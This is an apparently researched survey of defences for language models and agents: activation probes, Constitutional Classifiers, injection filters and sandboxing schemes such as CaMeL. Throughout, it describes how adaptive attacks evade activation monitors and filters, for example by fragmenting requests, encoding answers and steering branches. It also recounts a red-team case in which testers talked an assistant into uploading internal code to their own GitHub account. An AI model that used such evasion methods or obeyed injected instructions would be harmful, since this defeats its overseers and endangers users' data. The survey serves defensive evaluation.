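A *linear probe* leaves the model as it is and uses the activations to detect harmful requests or responses. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built one from the 450 prompts in XSTest. The safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". For each prompt, the software records the activations at one layer, averages them over the last eight tokens and rescales them. An ordinary linear classifier then learns a weight for each number, and the probe's score is

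$$s=w\cdot x+b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A high score means that the prompt is probably unsafe.

Probes need very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which develops filters for deployed models, estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. On fixed lists of jailbreaks, the probes were about as robust as the separate filters.

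Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with probes that stopped the model whenever they flagged any token of its response. With false refusal rates set to about the same level, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 9.0% of the time with a linear probe and 3.1% with rerouting, averaged over five settings. The attackers did not know about the probe.

A probe may partly respond to the same alarming words that a text filter would. Tsatsos compared his probes with classifiers that saw only the text. On XSTest, the probes' ROC AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On prompts from other collections, the advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. An employee who asks the office agent how to recognise a phishing email could easily trigger a false alarm.

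Detection also depends on which tokens a probe reads. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that use only the activations at a prompt's final token. They caught 72.2% of jailbreaks on Llama, 86.9% on Mistral and 63.6% on OLMo3. Making the probes 16 times wider barely helped on Mistral and made detection worse on OLMo3. The probes caught jailbreaks whose final-token activations still resembled those of a plain harmful request.

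### Checking several layers at once

A safeguard can check activations in several places in case an attacker disguises them in one. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) used signals from individual layers to bypass the layers that a jailbreak seemed to affect most. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal responses to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. According to the paper, an attack could escape by spreading its influence thinly across layers.

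Derya and Sunar's method, published in May 2026, checks whether the signals at different layers are consistent with each other. They developed it after breaking JBShield, a detector that scores each prompt for signs of harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak. JBShield raises an alarm only if both scores are high, so an attacker can evade it by lowering one of them. Its developers had reported that adaptive attacks succeeded 0% of the time, but Derya and Sunar's attacks succeeded 53.4% of the time in their strongest main test.

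Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), starts with 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts. At layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3, it finds the direction that separates the average activations of the two groups. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine between this direction and the activations at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then measures how unusual these numbers $f$ are for each group with the Mahalanobis distance

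$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average and $\Sigma$ describes how its 15 numbers vary, separately and together. A difference of 0.3 adds a lot to the distance if the number normally varies by 0.1, and much less if it normally varies by 0.3. RTV raises an alarm if the prompt is far from both groups. A plainly harmful request therefore passes, and the model itself has to refuse it.

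RTV had a ROC AUC of 0.99 on the attack that had broken JBShield. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. But Derya and Sunar had designed RTV around that attack. They also tested it on nine other types of attack, with 50 prompts each. RTV caught every prompt from five of them, but only 88% from GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. AutoDAN and PAIR write fluent prompts, whose activations are closer to those of harmless ones. JBShield did better on all three, though it had trained on 30 examples of each type and RTV had trained on none.

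Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took 13 times as many search steps per prompt as the attack on JBShield. Since it also failed more often, each success took about 100 times as many steps. On most prompts, the attack used nearly all of the 600 steps allowed, so a higher limit might have raised the success rate, though perhaps not by much, because the successful attacks needed only 181 steps on average.

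More seriously, the attack was supposed to make prompts look harmless to RTV, but the formula printed in the paper rewards the opposite, because its penalty shrinks as the 15 numbers move away from those of harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar tried five weights for this penalty and the smallest worked best, as expected if the penalty was hindering the attack. The formula may be a misprint, and they planned to release the code only after peer review. Until someone repeats the test, 7% is best treated as a lower bound on what a fully informed attacker can achieve. The experiments also cover only one model.

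### Can attackers hide harmful activity?

Zou and colleagues argued that the activations that produce a harmful output do not depend on the attack that causes it. If that were strictly true, an attacker could not avoid those activations without giving up the output. Most of the supporting evidence comes from jailbreaks whose creators were trying to get past the model's refusal and had no reason to evade a probe.

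The results are much worse when attackers do have a reason. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe on a middle layer that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adaptively attacked ones. The probe flagged scores above −5.2, and the attacked prompts scored −10.5 at most, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught any of them. Derya and Sunar also cite Bailey and colleagues, who found attacks that produced harmful output while the activations looked harmless to several detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance. According to Derya and Sunar, those attacks require direct access to the numbers that represent the input, which someone who can only send text doesn't have.

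A model can produce the same harmful output without the activations that a safeguard detects. These safeguards seem to protect against more unseen attacks than training against a single attack does, as long as the attacks were not built to evade them. An attacker who can download the model and knows the safeguard can search for activations that get past it, much as they would search for wording that gets past a filter. RTV's results suggest that checking several layers could make this search harder, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one test on one model, and the attack may have contained an error.

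False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. If one request in ten thousand were a jailbreak, only about 0.2% of RTV's alarms would be real at a 5% false-positive rate, even if it caught every jailbreak.

All of these methods also need access to the model's internals. Rerouting and latent adversarial training change its parameters, while probes and RTV need its activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually gets only text back, so it has to rely on the provider for these safeguards. A company that runs an open model can add them itself, but the jailbreak survey *SoK* points out that it has to repeat the training for every new model.

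Probes may be easier to carry over to new models. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each one. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the ROC AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. A rotation of 30 degrees still leaves 87% of the separation along the original direction, which helps explain why the old probes kept working. Tsatsos did not test the probes against adaptive attacks, and an attacker who had learned to evade a probe on the base model might be able to use the same method on later models.

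## Filters that screen inputs and outputs

Even a company that gets only text from a rented model can check what goes in and what comes out. The jailbreak survey *SoK* calls these checks pre-filters and post-filters. Model providers use them too. The best-documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes its 2026 successor.

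Both versions are designed to block *universal jailbreaks*, ways of wording requests that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. A trick that works on one question is less dangerous, because someone without scientific training would need reliable answers to many questions in a row.

### One request through two filters

Suppose a user of a chat service hides a question about purifying a restricted chemical inside a request for a short story. The input filter, a small language model, reads the whole request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score were above a set threshold, the service would refuse the request without passing it to the main model. But the story hides the question well enough that the score stays below the threshold.

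The service shows the user each word of the model's answer as it arrives, so the output filter has to check the answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, the filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. This score is near zero while the story sets the scene and rises when the chemistry begins. Once it passes the threshold, the service stops the answer, but the user keeps the words already shown.

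The filter has to learn this from examples whose labels apply to whole answers. Let $z_\tau$ be its raw score at token $\tau$, and let $\sigma$ convert a raw score into a probability. At each token $t$, training compares the label with

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first each token's score counts on its own, which keeps training stable, but by the end only the highest score so far counts. This matches real use, because a later low score cannot restore an answer the service has already cut off. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.6, the service cuts off the answer at the third token.

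A filter can correctly flag a harmful answer but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts and found that in 1.17% of attempts, the output filter stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared. While people were testing the system, an error in the surrounding software also let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

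### Training from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the harmless categories, a filter could easily learn to flag all chemistry.

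Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They removed any accidental refusals. Software then made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generated new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers added ordinary requests from contractors so that the filters would learn to recognize harmless use.

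This makes the filters quick to adapt. If a new danger emerges, the developer can add it to the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. But a danger that nobody thought to include in the rules will probably be missing from the training data of every filter built from them.

The researchers also trained the input filter to block requests that set up a code between the user and the model. The output filter receives only the answer, so it might fail to interpret a coded one.

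### Tests of the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions. About 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

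However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking that much traffic makes a system hard to get past, but also too restrictive to deploy.

The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Four reports included an answer to the most resistant question with at least half the usual detail, and more than 30 included one for the easiest question. The 2025 re-test of 12 defences counted a scenario as broken after a single success, and by that standard the prototype failed on every question.

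Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to argue that partly getting past the filters is less useful to someone making a weapon than having an unprotected model. They assume that making a weapon takes 50 steps and that a person with an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each one, which gives a 7.7% chance of completing all 50. The most successful tester got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they assume full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail, with a 50% chance of success, on the rest. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 falls to about 0.0002%. But the calculation treats every failed step as final. A real person could ask again or look elsewhere, so the filters' true benefit is probably much smaller.

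The researchers then built a version practical enough for a company to use, with smaller filters and a longer list of harmless categories. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. The refusal rate for ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so students and chemists are more likely to be refused.

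For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filter-protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's account of the test (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could update them in normal use. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the filters "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks.

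### What changed in the successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate filters for inputs and outputs. An attacker could get a harmful request past the input filter by scattering it in fragments through harmless text. The attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request, which the output filter did not receive.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but two attacks of this type lowered its score to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might preserve more of the model's ability.

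The successor replaces the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request and the answer together. This increased the computation required by half, because a larger model now had to read every answer. To reduce it, the developers screened all traffic with a lighter check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger filter. The lighter check was first a small language model and later a linear probe on the protected model's activations.

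The table compares these designs with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. An attack is "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
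| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is easy to believe, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge because the testers found so few high-risk attacks. At the rate in the top row, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four on average. The testers found one, and a result that low would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the rate had not changed. The evidence is better for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the top row's rate. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the rewards before the last two tests, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

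The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the design that runs a small model first. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside that programme did find one for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the attackers' effort and tools as well as on the filters.

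*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that improvement cannot come from the new design, because a rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. The refusal rate also includes correct refusals. At 0.05%, the filter would refuse 500 out of a million requests. If the million included 100 attacks and the filter caught them all, the other 400 refusals would be false alarms.

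### How a cheap check saves money

If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per request, the costly filter costs $c_2$, and the cheap check passes on a share $e$ of requests, the average cost per request is

$$c_1+e\,c_2$$

The small language model used about a third as much compute as the larger filter and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.43 of what running the larger filter on everything would take, and the small model accounted for 77% of that average. Any large further saving had to come from a first check that used less compute, and a probe uses almost none. With a probe passing on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was. This matches the saving that Anthropic measured.

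The arrangement explains only part of the fall in cost, because a newer base model and more efficient software had already cut the cost of running the expensive filter to a third.

False alarms from the lightweight probe do little harm because they use extra computing time but do not by themselves lead to a refusal. Out of a million requests, the probe flags about 55,000 for further checking, and the system refuses only 500. Misses are more serious because the more compute-intensive filter never checks an attack that the probe fails to flag. If the probe flags 98% of attacks and the second filter catches 95% of those, the system catches 93% overall. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low.

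When the probe forwards an exchange to the larger filter, the final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the larger filter. The probe can therefore still decide the outcome when the larger filter is unsure.

### The arithmetic of layers

Some systems instead use several filters, any of which can block a request by itself. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if the same attacks fool all three. In general, the share that gets past all three is

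$$P(\text{all miss})=m_1\times m_{2|1}\times m_{3|1,2}$$

where $m_1$ is the first filter's miss rate, $m_{2|1}$ is the share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses, and $m_{3|1,2}$ is the share of what gets past both that the third misses too. If the last two values are 50% and 70%, then 3.5% of attacks get through.

Even a modest weakness shared by all the filters can account for nearly all the attacks that get through. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and 5% of attacks use a code that none of them can read. If the filters err independently on the remaining attacks, about 5.01% of all attacks get past all three, fifty times as many as with full independence. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would barely help, and it would add false alarms.

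There is little published evidence on whether input and output filters fail independently. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input filter, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many it stops on its own. If that share is also three quarters, the two filters' errors look independent on these prompts, whereas a share of 95% would mean that the filters have a weakness in common.

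*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares how three detectors rank about 7,000 exchanges from human jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they are. Two are language models that read the text, and the third is a probe. The two language models ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the larger language model did, even though all three detectors had learned from the same kind of training data. Combining the larger language model with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller one.

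This supports building layers that use different information. It does not justify multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often an attack would get past all of them, because two detectors can rank attacks differently overall and still miss the same few. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger text filter.

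These calculations assume a fixed set of attacks. If the attacker adapts, the difficulty of finding the shared blind spot matters more than its size.

### Filters for prompt injection

Several openly available filters try to detect prompt injection, including PromptGuard, PIGuard and one from Protect AI. A company can run them on its own machines and put them between the office agent and its incoming mail. In the 2025 re-test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks got past each filter in at least 71% of scenarios.

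The two tests measured different things, so this result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, although it looks far worse. The attacker in the re-test needed only one success per scenario, while Anthropic's testers needed one method that worked on most questions. The filters also have different jobs. Anthropic's rules describe forbidden subjects, which few ordinary conversations come near. A prompt injection can be about anything, and a request to forward last month's invoices may read the same whether a manager or a stranger wrote it.

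The same difference helps explain the false alarms. Business email is full of instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions will flag a lot of it. This is probably part of why PIGuard and Protect AI's filter blocked so much ordinary work in the re-test. PromptGuard blocked very little, but it also stopped few attacks.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters that score text against fixed categories handle known attacks well but cope poorly with an agent's varied work. Many developers now have a full language model review the user's request, what the agent has read and the action it proposes before the agent may proceed. Such a reviewer could notice that nobody asked for the invoices. But the paper also shows that an attacker can cause delays by planting text that makes the reviewer reason for much longer.

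### Rapid response

Even if developers cannot build a filter that stops every new attack, they may still be able to stop an attack the second time it is used. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter can adapt after seeing only a few examples.

Researchers used six jailbreak methods against three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). Once someone notices one successful jailbreak of each type, a language model describes how each example works and writes about 1,000 variations on it aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the input filter on these variations together with ordinary requests, and adjusts its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

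Retraining the filter on one example of each attack method, along with variations of that example, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of each method that the filter had not trained on, such as one that used a different code, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Retraining on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12% across both groups of attacks, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations.

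A simpler approach was to have a language model write text patterns that match the known attacks. After one example, this also cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 15-fold, but like antivirus signatures, it worked much less well against the altered versions.

Retraining only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. The increase may be somewhat larger on other requests, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. The altered attacks were also prepared in advance, so nobody attacked the updated filter knowing how it had changed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it.

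Users remain exposed from the first successful attack until the new filter is running. That period includes the time to notice the attack and the time to retrain, test and install the filter. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they did not measure either delay. If an attack works 200 times a day, takes two days to notice and one more to block, it will work about 600 times. Blocking it within an hour of noticing it, instead of a day, would still leave about 400 successful attacks, so faster detection could prevent more of them in this case.

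Attackers are easier to detect when they have to practise on the live system, where Anthropic says it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters. Attackers who practise elsewhere don't leave this record of triggered filters.

Rapid response also works best when no single failure does much damage. A provider may tolerate a few hundred rude or misleading answers while it prepares an update, but updating the filter after a customer list is stolen will not undo the theft.

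## Limits on what an AI agent can do

Some attacks will fool the model despite its training and filters, so an agent's designers also have to limit what a fooled model can do. They put these limits in ordinary code outside the model, so an attacker cannot get around them by persuading the model.

Tests of recent models support this assumption. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from the company LaunchSafe, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others.

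Database programmers once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. They solved it by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text. English grammar doesn't separate instructions from data, so an agent's designers have to separate them outside the model.

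### Four weaknesses that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team kept finding the same four problems in agents built with different software.

| Weakness | What the testers could do | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internal network could use the agent | Act with another employee's access | Serve only authorised users, each with their own permissions |
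| Tools that could run any code | Run their own commands on the agent's machine | A short list of permitted commands, inside a sandbox |
| No limits on outgoing connections | Send data out and control the machine directly | Block every destination the task does not need |
| Passwords and keys within the agent's reach | Get the agent to reveal them in the chat | Keep them in a separate program |

The first remedy is to apply least privilege. If an employee cannot open the salary file, an agent working for that employee should not be able to either. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three colleagues. They recommend applying the user's permissions when the agent searches for data, so that forbidden records never reach the model. Telling the model to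 keep the records secret is much weaker. NVIDIA's testers often got agents to comply by claiming to be administrators, and a second model that reviewed the agent's actions could be fooled in similar ways.

According to Rittenhouse and Johnson, the most important rule for agents is that the software should refuse every tool call that a policy doesn't expressly allow. A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, as with the functions in a model file. But an allowed action can permit more than it appears to. Coding agents routinely install packages and run tests, and either command can run whatever code the package or test contains.

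Such commands should therefore run in a sandbox, which for an agent is a boundary around the files it can read and change and the machines it can contact. The boundary has to cover settings files too. NVIDIA warns that an agent with no tool for running commands may still be able to change a file that another program later executes. A sandbox also does little to prevent misuse of the tools inside it. If the office agent has a password and internet access, it can leak the password from inside the sandbox.

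Blocking outgoing connections made the testers' work slower and less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent. They could still extract passwords through the chat, so network limits do not make it safe to leave secrets where the agent can read them.

In SC Media, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes two ways to keep secrets away from an agent. In the simpler version, the agent writes a request and a separate program adds the password before sending it. But an attacker could fool the agent into addressing the request to the attacker's server, and the program would send the password there. In the stronger version, the agent only chooses a named action and fills in its inputs, and the separate program writes the whole request. McKerchar found no single project that fully provides this.

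### A permission the agent was supposed to have

Help Net Security reports a test in which Mandiant's red team attacked an internal assistant that managed a company's code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub, where many companies store code, was on the list of approved sites. The assistant copied sensitive internal code and uploaded it to the testers' account.

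The assistant was allowed to read the code and to contact GitHub. The rule checked which site the code was going to, but not whose account. Hiding the company's passwords would not have helped, because the testers supplied their own token. A rule that allowed uploads only to the company's own repositories would have stopped the theft. The upload tool probably has to enforce that rule, since a network filter can usually read only the site's name in an encrypted request.

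OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes agents that gave testers data that should have been available only from corporate devices. Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, told Infosecurity Magazine (*AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*) that once his testers had got into a company's systems, they had its approved AI tools steal the data for them.

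### CaMeL and an email that asks for a file

An allow-list cannot easily distinguish a file an employee wants to send from one an attacker wants sent. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, is designed to make this distinction by recording where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. In that proposal, a privileged model plans the work without ever reading untrusted content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

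Suppose an employee tells the office agent, "Send Maria the file she asks for in her latest email." Maria is an outside auditor. An attacker has forged an email in her name that asks for the customer list to be sent to a new address.

The privileged model sees only the employee's sentence. From it, the model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

| Step of the plan | What performs it | Label on the result |
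|---|---|---|
| 1. Get Maria's latest email | Email tool | Untrusted |
| 2. Find the name of the file she wants | Quarantined model | Untrusted, from the email |
| 3. Find the address to send it to | Quarantined model | Untrusted, from the email |
| 4. Get the file | Document tool | Readable by sales staff only |
| 5. Send the file to the address | Email tool, after a policy check | None |

A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. If the forged email also tells the agent to delete the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the quarantined model cannot add one.

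The email can still affect the values that the program uses. In steps 2 and 3, the quarantined model returns "customer list" and the attacker's address, exactly as the plan told it to. Willison's original design would have sent the file at this point, a flaw that the DeepMind researchers pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter instead keeps track of how each value arose. If it computes a value $c$ from $a$ and $b$, the labels combine as

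$$\text{sources}(c)=\text{sources}(a)\cup\text{sources}(b),\qquad \text{readers}(c)=\text{readers}(a)\cap\text{readers}(b)$$

For example, a summary of a sales file and a finance file has both files as sources, so only people allowed to read both files can read the summary.

Before step 5, the interpreter checks the email against the company's policy. The policy might require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment and that the address already be in the company's contact list. The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to approve it.

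The check would have passed if the forged email had kept Maria's real address and named a different file that she is allowed to read. Maria would have received the wrong file, which would have done little harm. The harm would be greater if the attacker had taken over her account, because the labels record that the address is Maria's but not who is reading her mail.

### CaMeL's results and remaining gaps

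According to LaunchSafe, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% without it. No prompt injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. With CaMeL, the agent used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, which may come from an earlier version of the DeepMind paper.

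An attack success rate of zero on a fixed set of attacks would be weak evidence that a filter is secure. It is stronger evidence for this design, because no wording can add a step to a finished plan. However, this guarantee covers only the sequence of steps. Protecting the data also depends on correct labels and well-written policies.

Labels can be wrong when they are first assigned. CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so if an employee pastes a paragraph from a web page into a request, CaMeL treats any instructions in it as the employee's own. In the GitHub test, the testers gave the assistant its instructions directly, so CaMeL would have turned their request into a plan. Only a label restricting the code to employees, together with a policy enforcing it, would have stopped the upload.

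CaMeL is also not designed to protect text that a person will read. If the employee asks only for a summary of the inbox, the plan has no step that sends anything, but a malicious email can still make the summary false.

Information can also leak through an agent's behaviour. If a plan contacts an outside website once for each unpaid invoice, the website's owner can count the requests and learn how many invoices are unpaid without receiving any of them. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this kind in their system. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting how many times a loop can run when the number depends on confidential data.

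Tasks are hardest when untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. If a user says "Do whatever the client's email asks", the privileged model has nothing to plan from. Even a narrower request, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email is an invitation, lets the sender influence the agent's actions.

### Later designs

In FIDES (2025), the planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, but it still can't see the untrusted text. Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. The Progent paper reports that this cut the success rate of AgentDojo's prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0%.

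LaunchSafe tested Progent again with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a small set of AgentDojo tasks. The adaptive attack presented a harmful action as a routine one that the user had already authorised.

| Simulated application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
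| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but it halved the number of workspace tasks the agent completed, even though no attack on those tasks had succeeded without it. The protected agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. With a stronger model, the drop in completed tasks might be smaller. The result of the adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the disguise also seems to have made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction. LaunchSafe builds security tools of this type, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it discloses that it did not try its strongest possible attacks.

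*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which enforces written rules on an existing agent. One rule lets the agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once the agent has taken in both untrusted text and sensitive data. In five trials, no attack succeeded and the agent completed its harmless task every time. When the agent had only a warning in its prompt, all five attacks succeeded. With only five trials, however, the true success rate of attacks against FORGE could still be as high as 45%.

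CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given position could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The planner also can't see the screen, so it has to anticipate everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write plans with a branch for each possibility. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

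On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to close any cookie notice, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the screen against the web page's code and having a second model confirm each choice, then designed attacks to expose the limits of both checks.

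*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a newer design that also limits which websites the agent can contact. It completed 36.8% of 361 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. A small model working alone completed 23.5%, but COBRA combined that model with GPT-5 as its planner. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of a stronger planner and cannot measure how much the security measures reduce the agent's usefulness.

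### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a company can apply before it builds anything. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

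The office agent has all three capabilities. It reads email from strangers, searches the customer records and sends replies. An attacker needs all three to steal the customer list, because they have to reach the agent by email, get it to look up the list and have it send the list out in a reply.

The company could remove any one of them. It could let the agent read only email from trusted senders (leaving B and C), or keep it away from private data (leaving A and C). Or it could let the agent write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft (leaving A and B). The last option is probably the most practical, because an email assistant that cannot read a new customer's message would not be very useful.

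An agent's configuration can also change during a session. The agent might research a topic on the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. The change has to last for the rest of the session, because an instruction from the web may still be in the text the agent reads.

Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. An agent without access to private data can still send spam, and an agent that cannot communicate can still give its user false information. A company can also appear to follow the rule without being protected. A sender the company trusts may forward a malicious document. Two agents may each have only two of the properties but have all three when they work together. For example, one may read strangers' email and pass text to another that can access customer records and send messages.

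### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

All of these designs need somebody to decide what the agent may do. CaMeL uses a separate policy for each tool, written as a Python function. Tallam and Miller point out that a company with hundreds of tools could easily end up with duplicated or contradictory rules. They recommend writing the rules in a language made for access policies, keeping them in one place, and reusing common ones such as "share only within the company".

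Progent saves labour by having a language model write the rules and update them as the agent works. This brings back part of the original problem, because an attacker may be able to fool that model. LaunchSafe's adaptive attack targeted it.

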